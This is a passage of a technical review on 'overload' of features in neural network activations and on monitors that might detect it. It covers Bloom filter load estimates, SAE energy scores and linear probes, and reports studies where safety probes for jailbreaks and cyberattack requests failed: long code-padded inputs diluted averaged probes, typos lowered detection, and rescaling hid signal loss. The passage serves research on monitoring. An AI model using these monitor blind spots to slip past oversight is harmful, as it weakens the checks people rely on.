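Attention spread too thinly could also explain nearly all of these results, since adding items divides the attention weights among more positions. Gong (2026), in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, tested this explanation on 15 language models with 70 million to 14 billion parameters. In the N-back task, a model reads a sequence of letters and judges whether each one matches the letter N places earlier. The score, d′, measures how well the model separates matches from non-matches, with 0 meaning chance. The median d′ fell from 2.57 at N = 1 to 0.91 at N = 4 and 0.52 at N = 6. The sequence always had 24 letters, so its length can't explain the decline.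 Because the length was fixed, it is also unclear whether more features were active at N = 6 than at N = 1.

Most errors involved lures, letters that match an earlier letter at a distance close to N but not equal to it. At N = 2, the models labeled 79% of lures as matches, compared with 4% of other non-matches. When the models missed a true match, the heads most important for the task attended to the wrong place only 7% to 16% of the time, which suggests that poorly aimed attention was not the main cause. When the models labeled a lure as a match, these heads usually did attend to the lure, as heads that search for a matching letter would. But a linear classifier trained on the models' activations could distinguish lures from true matches almost perfectly at N = 2, while the models' own answers barely did, so the models failed to use information that their activations contained.

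Gong then changed the models' activations to see what would improve their answers.

| Change | Median change in d′ |
|---|---|
| Sharpen the attention of the three most important heads | +0.05 |
| Halve the letter information of all items except the target | +0.60 |
| Remove random directions instead | −0.03 |

Weakening the competing letters helped in 42 of 43 combinations of model and N. It reduced false alarms and hardly affected correct detections. In the largest model, it raised d′ at N = 3 from 1.60 to 3.38. Of the tests in this section, this one comes closest to lowering the load inside a language model and seeing its errors disappear. The result is strong evidence against thin attention as the main cause.

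The improvement from removing the competing letters doesn't establish that overlapping directions cause the errors, because it would also occur if the model kept every letter distinct but confused their positions when making its decision. The control with random directions is also weak, because 19 random directions out of at least 512 contain less than 4% of an activation's content on average. A better control would remove an equal amount of unrelated content from the same positions. If that helped as much as removing the letters, the total load would be the problem. If only removing letters helped, the errors would come from easily confused items, however few features were active.

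## Monitors that could detect overload

A single query to a Bloom filter cannot reveal a false positive, but the array as a whole shows how full it is. If n items set a share f of the b bits to 1, then f is close to 1 − e^(−hn/b). Solving this for n gives an estimate of the load:

n ≈ −(b/h) · ln(1 − f).

Suppose 7,534 of 10,000 bits are 1 and the filter has seven hash functions. The estimated number of stored items is −(10,000/7) · ln 0.2466, or 2,000, with a typical error of about 18 items from chance collisions between hashes. At 4,000 items, the filter wrongly accepts 64% of absent items, but the estimate's typical error is still only about 1.3%. The estimate is more reliable than the filter's answers to individual queries because it averages over the whole array, whereas a query reads seven bits.

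The share of 1s also gives the false-positive rate, f^h, which is 14% in this example. This rate is still right for ordinary queries if an attacker chose the items to set as many new bits as possible, although the estimated number of items is then far too high. A monitor for a neural network would need a similar quantity that reflects the whole activation and rises before individual readouts fail.

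### The length of an activation

If feature directions are random, a monitor could estimate the number of active features from the length of the activation. With k features active at value 1, the squared length is about k, because the overlaps between the directions mostly cancel. At a width of 4,096, it typically differs from k by about 2%, so 40 active features give a squared length of 39 to 41, and 80 give 78 to 82.

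Li and colleagues proved that, for Gaussian directions, the readouts of inactive features on a given activation follow a bell curve whose spread is exactly the activation's length divided by √d. The length therefore measures the interference itself, whether it comes from many features or a few strong ones. It also reflects active features that the layer never reads, which a list of known features could omit.

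In trained networks, length is a less reliable guide to how many features are active, because features differ in strength. One feature with the value 10 adds as much to the squared length as 100 features with the value 1. In the small Qwen model discussed earlier, 5% of the coordinates held 57% of the squared length. If that part stayed constant while the rest of the squared length doubled, the length would rise by only 20%.

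A monitor also has to measure the activation's length before the model rescales it for the next layer, because rescaling makes the length the same for every input. Each layer also adds its own output to the activation, so a reading can be interpreted only by comparing it with normal readings at the same layer.

Learned geometry is the most serious problem. With the three vectors in a plane, the activation's length falls to zero just when the readouts fail. Features that share a direction cause a similar problem. In the earlier example, groups of ten features always occur together in training, and each member's direction is only 1/√10 long. If 200 active features form 20 complete groups, the squared length is about 200 and every readout is correct. If they come from 200 different groups, the squared length is about 20 and all of them are missed. An alarm for long activations would therefore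 go off in the first case but not the second.

In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) measured how typos affect the length and direction of activations. They replaced letters with ones from neighbouring keys in 100 prompts, without changing the number of tokens, and tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 4 E4B. At the misspelt token, the activation rotated by 43 to 56 degrees on average, but its length hardly changed.

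A monitor that measures only the activation's length would have missed this shift, but the shift may not have been overload. If a typo only added features at right angles to the existing ones, a rotation of 43 degrees would make the activation 37% longer, and one of 56 degrees would make it 79% longer. The length stayed roughly the same, so the typos seem mostly to have replaced features, as rewording did in the experiments described earlier, unless something else holds the length steady. A small rise in activity could still have gone undetected, because 10% more features of equal strength would lengthen the activation by only 5%.

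### Counts, reconstruction errors and the energy score

An SAE detects features individually, so it could in principle count them even where length is misleading. Suresh and colleagues tested whether this count could identify successful jailbreaks. They used a one-class support vector machine, an algorithm that learns the boundary of normal data, and gave it only the number of additional latents active at the last token of the prompt. It classified 67.8% of the jailbreak attempts correctly, compared with 54% for labelling every attempt unsuccessful.

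The count of active latents also depends on which features usually occur together. Shi and colleagues explain that an SAE can lower its sparsity penalty by using one latent for a combination of features instead of one for each. If 40 active features form 20 familiar pairs, an SAE might use 20 latents for them. It might need 40 latents for 40 features in unfamiliar combinations, so the count would double even though the load was the same. The count can also be too low. Shi and colleagues cite a test on synthetic data in which some latents had the right direction but stayed at zero whenever their feature was present.

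Reconstruction error should rise if the activation contains something that the SAE cannot represent, but it also varies a lot on ordinary text. In experiments that Shi and colleagues review, a linear prediction from the activation explained 70% to 95% of the variation in the squared error, and larger SAEs tended to do badly on the same contexts as smaller ones. A high error is therefore normal for some text, and an alarm threshold should allow for that.

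Suresh and colleagues combined the two signals in an energy score:

F(x) = ‖x − Dz‖² / s + Σ zᵢ · ln((1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ).

Here x is the activation, z lists the strengths of the latents, and Dz is the SAE's reconstruction of x. The first term is the squared error divided by s, the median squared error on the SAE's training data. In the sum, pᵢ is the share of training examples on which latent i was active. A latent active on one example in 1,000 adds 6.9 to the score per unit of strength, one active on one in ten adds 2.2, and one active on more than half lowers the score.

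The second term therefore depends as much on how rare the active latents are as on how many there are. Replacing ten latents that activate one time in ten with ten that activate one time in a thousand, all at strength 1, would raise the score from 22 to 69 without changing the count. An input that activates many common latents might score no higher than one that activates a few rare ones.

In the small GPT-2 trained on stories without typos, the mean SAE score at layer 6 was 527.9 on clean text and 568.7 when half of the words had typos. The score also varied with style. Modern poetry averaged 558.0, and correctly spelt Shakespeare averaged 600.4, which is higher than the score for stories with typos in half their words. In Llama, typos in 80% of the words raised the mean from 771.8 to 858.9, but the scores for clean and misspelt text overlapped more than in GPT-2.

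Suresh and colleagues compared the score with two established measures of unfamiliarity on the GPT-2 data. Entropy measures how uncertain the model's predictions are. Mahalanobis distance measures how far an activation lies from the training average, allowing for how much activations normally vary in each direction. The table gives the AUROC for telling clean samples from misspelt ones.

| Measure | Typos in 20% of words | Typos in 80% of words |
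|---|---|---|
| Energy score | 0.815 | 0.999 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.762 | 0.982 |
| Entropy | 0.573 | 0.784 |

At 20%, the energy scores of clean and misspelt text overlap heavily. The score has almost no correlation with entropy (0.09) or Mahalanobis distance (−0.07), so it may detect something they miss. But at 80% the correlations are 0.43 and 0.66, so the measures largely agree under a strong shift. Mahalanobis distance also comes close to the energy score without needing an SAE.

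None of these tests varied the number of active features while keeping the text familiar. They support using the energy score to detect unfamiliar text, but using it to measure load would require separate evidence.

### Why a TopK SAE cannot report the load

Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (July 2026) describe another detector in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They trained SAEs on several layers of two image classifiers, a vision transformer and ResNet-50. For each of the 1,000 image classes, they stored the average strength of each latent at each layer. To test a new image, the detector computes the cosine similarity between the image's latent strengths and the stored averages for the predicted class at each layer, then takes the mean over the layers. A low mean marks the image as unfamiliar.

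On images of things outside the 1,000 classes, the method reached an average AUROC of 0.924 with the vision transformer, against 0.894 for the best of seven other methods. With ResNet-50 the lead was negligible, at 0.896 against 0.893. Results also varied widely between datasets. With a threshold that accepts 95% of normal images, the transformer version wrongly accepted 3.5% of handwritten digits but 84% of the images in the hardest set. Using several layers instead of only the last improved detection on every dataset, and corrupted photographs were easiest to detect in earlier layers. This fits the earlier suggestion that signs of overload would be clearest soon after it began.

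However, the method cannot measure how many features are active. Its TopK SAEs return a fixed number of latents, either 128 or 384 of 2,048 in the vision transformer, even for an image that activates 500 features. Cosine similarity then removes the overall strength of the latents, which might have indicated that many features were active. The method can therefore detect only that a different set of latents is active. Karmacharya and colleagues list the fixed number as a limitation because some images need more concepts than others.

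A TopK SAE might still give indirect signs of load. Because it keeps a fixed number of latents, its reconstruction error should grow as more features are left out, and the weakest latent it keeps should become stronger. Other changes in the image would also affect both signs, so they would need calibration on inputs with a known number of features.

### A probe suffers the same interference

Language model monitors often use probes, small classifiers trained to detect one property from the model's activations. A linear probe is a readout with a learned direction and a threshold, so interference affects it as it affects any other readout. How it fails depends on whether the activation has been rescaled.

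Suppose a layer has a width of 4,096 and random feature directions. A developer sets a probe's threshold at 0.23, which gives 1% false positives when 40 features are active. The table shows what happens as more features become active, both for the raw activation and for the activation rescaled to its length with 40 active features.

| Features active | False positives, raw | Misses, raw | False positives, rescaled | Misses, rescaled |
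|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1% | Almost none | 1% | Almost none |
| 160 | 12% | Almost none | 1% | 0.3% |
| 320 | 21% | 0.3% | 1% | 11% |
| 640 | 28% | 3% | 1% | 42% |

On raw activations, overload makes the probe fire more and more often, which its operators would soon notice. On rescaled activations, overload shrinks only the signal, as in the rounded codes described earlier, so the probe stops detecting the property it was built to detect while its false-positive rate stays the same. If that property is rare, the operators would see almost no difference in how often the probe fires.

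A probe can also be right when the model is wrong. Conjunctions can fail at a load where single features are still readable, so a set of accurate single-feature probes may give the all-clear while the next layer makes errors. Li and colleagues describe an audit that checks the conjunctions themselves. With a million features there are about 500 billion pairs, but if each neuron adds two readouts and fires above 1.5, only five readouts matter:

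- The highest active and the highest inactive readout must add up to no more than 1.5.
- The two highest inactive readouts must add up to no more than 1.5.
- The two lowest active readouts must add up to more than 1.5.

If all three conditions hold, every conjunction is correct, and no output can change until some readout moves by at least half the smallest margin. The audit works for any directions, random or learned. Like the slack described earlier, however, it requires knowing which features are active, so it is more useful in tests with constructed inputs than in live monitoring. Li and colleagues propose applying it to trained toy networks to see whether these few extreme readouts predict which inputs fail.

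When it is known what the correct answer should depend on, a monitor can read that information from the model's activations and compare it with the model's output. In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) gave 16 language models eight name-task pairs, then 64 random tokens, then a question about one name. When the models answered wrongly, a linear probe identified the right task about 32% of the time on average, while random guessing among the eight would score 12.5%. A score based on whether the probe and the model agreed raised the AUROC for detecting wrong answers by 0.079 over the model's own confidence. The probe's confidence alone added almost nothing.

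The disagreement score was not clearly better than the entropy of the model's answers, which requires no probe. But the probe could also help correct errors. Steering the activation towards the probe's answer raised accuracy in all eight models tested, by 17 percentage points on average, while a random change of the same size corrected far fewer errors. So in at least some failures, the model's activations contained the information, but the model did not use it. Overloaded conjunctions would produce this pattern, but so would confusion between similar items.

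### How probes hold up on longer and unfamiliar inputs

Probes often fail under distribution shift, and the largest failure in recent work looks at first like overload. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The training attacks were shorter than 10,000 tokens. The long test inputs, up to about a million tokens, were requests surrounded by computer code.

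| How the probe combines tokens | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of a linear readout | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention-weighted average | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest average over a ten-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Highest single-token scores, 20 heads | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |

The probe that averaged a linear readout across tokens missed nearly every long attack. The probe that used the most suspicious ten-token window missed only 3%, although it too was trained only on short inputs, so the activations near the request still contained the evidence. Averaging diluted that evidence, since a 1,000-token attack makes up about a tenth of a percent of a 900,000-token input. The failure came from how the monitor combined readouts across tokens, and it provides little evidence about crowding within one activation.

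The last row shows the opposite error. A probe that reacts to the highest score anywhere in the input is more likely to give a false alarm on longer inputs. A load gauge applied to every token would have the same problem. If it gave a false alarm on 0.2% of tokens, independently, it would go off at least once in 86% of harmless 1,000-token inputs.

Small edits can also weaken a probe. David and colleagues trained one on 29 datasets to detect malicious prompts from Llama 3.1 8B's activations at the last token of the user's message. At a 1% false-positive rate, it detected 97.4% of malicious prompts. About three ordinary typing errors per message, mostly near the end, lowered this to 85.4%. A more complex classifier at the same token did no better, but probes that used all tokens lost at most 0.5 points.

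When every second word had a typo, using all tokens no longer helped in every case. The single-token probe lost 6.9 points, while a probe that took an attention-weighted average of all tokens lost 3.8 and one that averaged them equally lost 16.8.

The best repair for the single-token probe was to append about 30 fixed tokens to the user's message, read the activation at the end of them, and discard them before the model replied. This raised detection on misspelt prompts to 98.7%. It works because the effect of a typo falls below 15% of its original size within about ten tokens. The same method could make an overload monitor worse, because the fixed tokens dominate the activation where the probe reads. If too many features were active earlier in the message, there might be little trace of it there.

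Larger shifts in the data reduce probe accuracy more than typos do. When David and colleagues tested probes on datasets left out of training, accuracy fell from over 99% to between 77% and 81%, even without typos. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) reports a similar weakness in probes that predict whether a model's long answers are correct. Probes trained on one kind of task did poorly on another, but probes trained and tested on the same kind still did well. The activations still contained the information, but its relation to correctness had changed, which is a different problem from interference that obscures it.

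Probes built on SAE latents do not solve this. In a comparison reviewed by Shi and colleagues, they did worse on average than ordinary logistic regression under distribution shift, and when training data were scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled.

### Alarms when overload is rare

A detector with a high AUROC can still produce mostly false alarms. Suresh and colleagues report how well thresholds on the energy score separated clean stories from stories with typos in 80% of the words. The last column of the table adds the assumption that one input in 1,000 has this many typos.

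| Threshold above the clean mean | Clean inputs flagged | Misspelt inputs caught | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 14.8% | 100% | 0.7% |
| 2 standard deviations | 2.3% | 99.8% | 4% |
| 2.5 standard deviations | 0.9% | 98.2% | 10% |
| 3 standard deviations | 0.2% | 88.6% | 31% |

With a threshold of two standard deviations, the detector correctly classifies nearly 98% of clean inputs and almost all misspelt ones. In a million inputs, 1,000 of them misspelt, it would catch 998 of the misspelt inputs but also flag about 23,000 clean ones. With a threshold of three standard deviations, it would flag only about 2,000 clean inputs but miss 114 misspelt ones.

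These figures are for text so badly misspelt that the errors are obvious without a monitor. With typos in 20% of the words, the AUROC of 0.815 implies much worse results. If the scores for clean and misspelt inputs follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flags 0.2% of clean inputs would catch only about 5% of misspelt ones, and fewer than 3% of alarms would be correct. Even a correct alarm would only mean that the text was unfamiliar, and perhaps only a fraction of unfamiliar inputs cause overload.

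The usefulness of such alarms depends on how they are checked. A person could not review 23,000 false alarms for every thousand real cases, but a system could send 2.4% of its inputs to a slower check. Kramár and colleagues accounted for the rarity of attacks when setting their thresholds by weighting the false-positive rate on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as the rate of missed attacks.

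### Decoy features, stress tests and fallback

A monitor could measure interference without counting the active features by reading directions that should be inactive. Random directions are a poor choice because their readouts have a spread of length/√d, so they only measure the length again. Features that the model uses but the input certainly lacks would be better decoys, because their readouts include the learned overlaps. For example, a service that handles only English tax questions might use features for chess openings or Korean grammar as decoys.

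If their readouts were independent, 1,000 decoys would give the spread of the interference to within about 2%. The monitor has to record their raw values rather than only threshold crossings, because crossings are rare in so small a sample. In the example with a million features, when 64 features are active, an inactive feature has one chance in 32,000 of crossing the threshold. A thousand decoys would produce a false positive on only about 3% of such inputs, even though nearly all of them have false positives somewhere in the layer.

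Decoys don't help once the activation vector is rescaled to a constant length, because the spread of the interference then no longer depends on the load. The monitor would instead need a feature known to be present, such as one produced by a fixed phrase in every prompt. That feature's readout should halve when the number of active features quadruples. Either control could also fail for reasons unrelated to load, because the model may associate the chosen feature with something in the input.

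A monitor could use its load estimate to adjust a probe's threshold as well as to raise an alarm. For conjunctions with 1,024 active features, Li and colleagues calculated that a fixed threshold of 1.5 requires 30% to 46% more width than a threshold set from the width, the number of features and the number active. Choosing the best single threshold for each input, with full knowledge of its readouts, reduced the width needed for 50% success by only another 2% to 7%.

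A gauge can serve as an alarm only after someone has established which readings precede errors. Developers could do this in a stress test before release, using the two kinds of experiment proposed earlier, one that adds features in small steps and one that changes only their combinations. They would record the gauge's readings alongside the errors in the model's output. If errors rose in the second experiment while the readings stayed level, the gauge would fail to warn of errors on unfamiliar inputs.

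Existing tests cover parts of this. Kramár and colleagues tested probes on long inputs, which exposed a failure that short inputs had hidden. Ravulapalli and colleagues trained probes once, froze them, and tested them with new words, new distracting text and an unseen level of interference in the prompt. Under each change, the disagreement score remained better than the model's own confidence in all six models tested. In both studies, however, the load was in the text, and neither measured how many features were active.

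Kramár and colleagues ran a more practical test of fallback. They used a probe's classification when its score was clearly high or low, and passed uncertain cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to act as a classifier. When they passed on about 8% of inputs, the combination made fewer errors than either classifier alone, although the error bars were wide.

That system uses the probe's score to measure uncertainty, but overload could produce a confident wrong score. Dilution did this to the averaging probe, which scored long attacks as harmless. A separate load gauge could send such inputs to the slower check regardless of the probe's score. The slower check must also work on these inputs. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 6% of the long attacks, but the smaller Flash-Lite missed 55%. Another fallback would be to split a crowded input and process the parts separately. Vision-language models were more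 accurate when they received objects in separate images. Splitting would work only for tasks that don't depend on seeing all the parts together.
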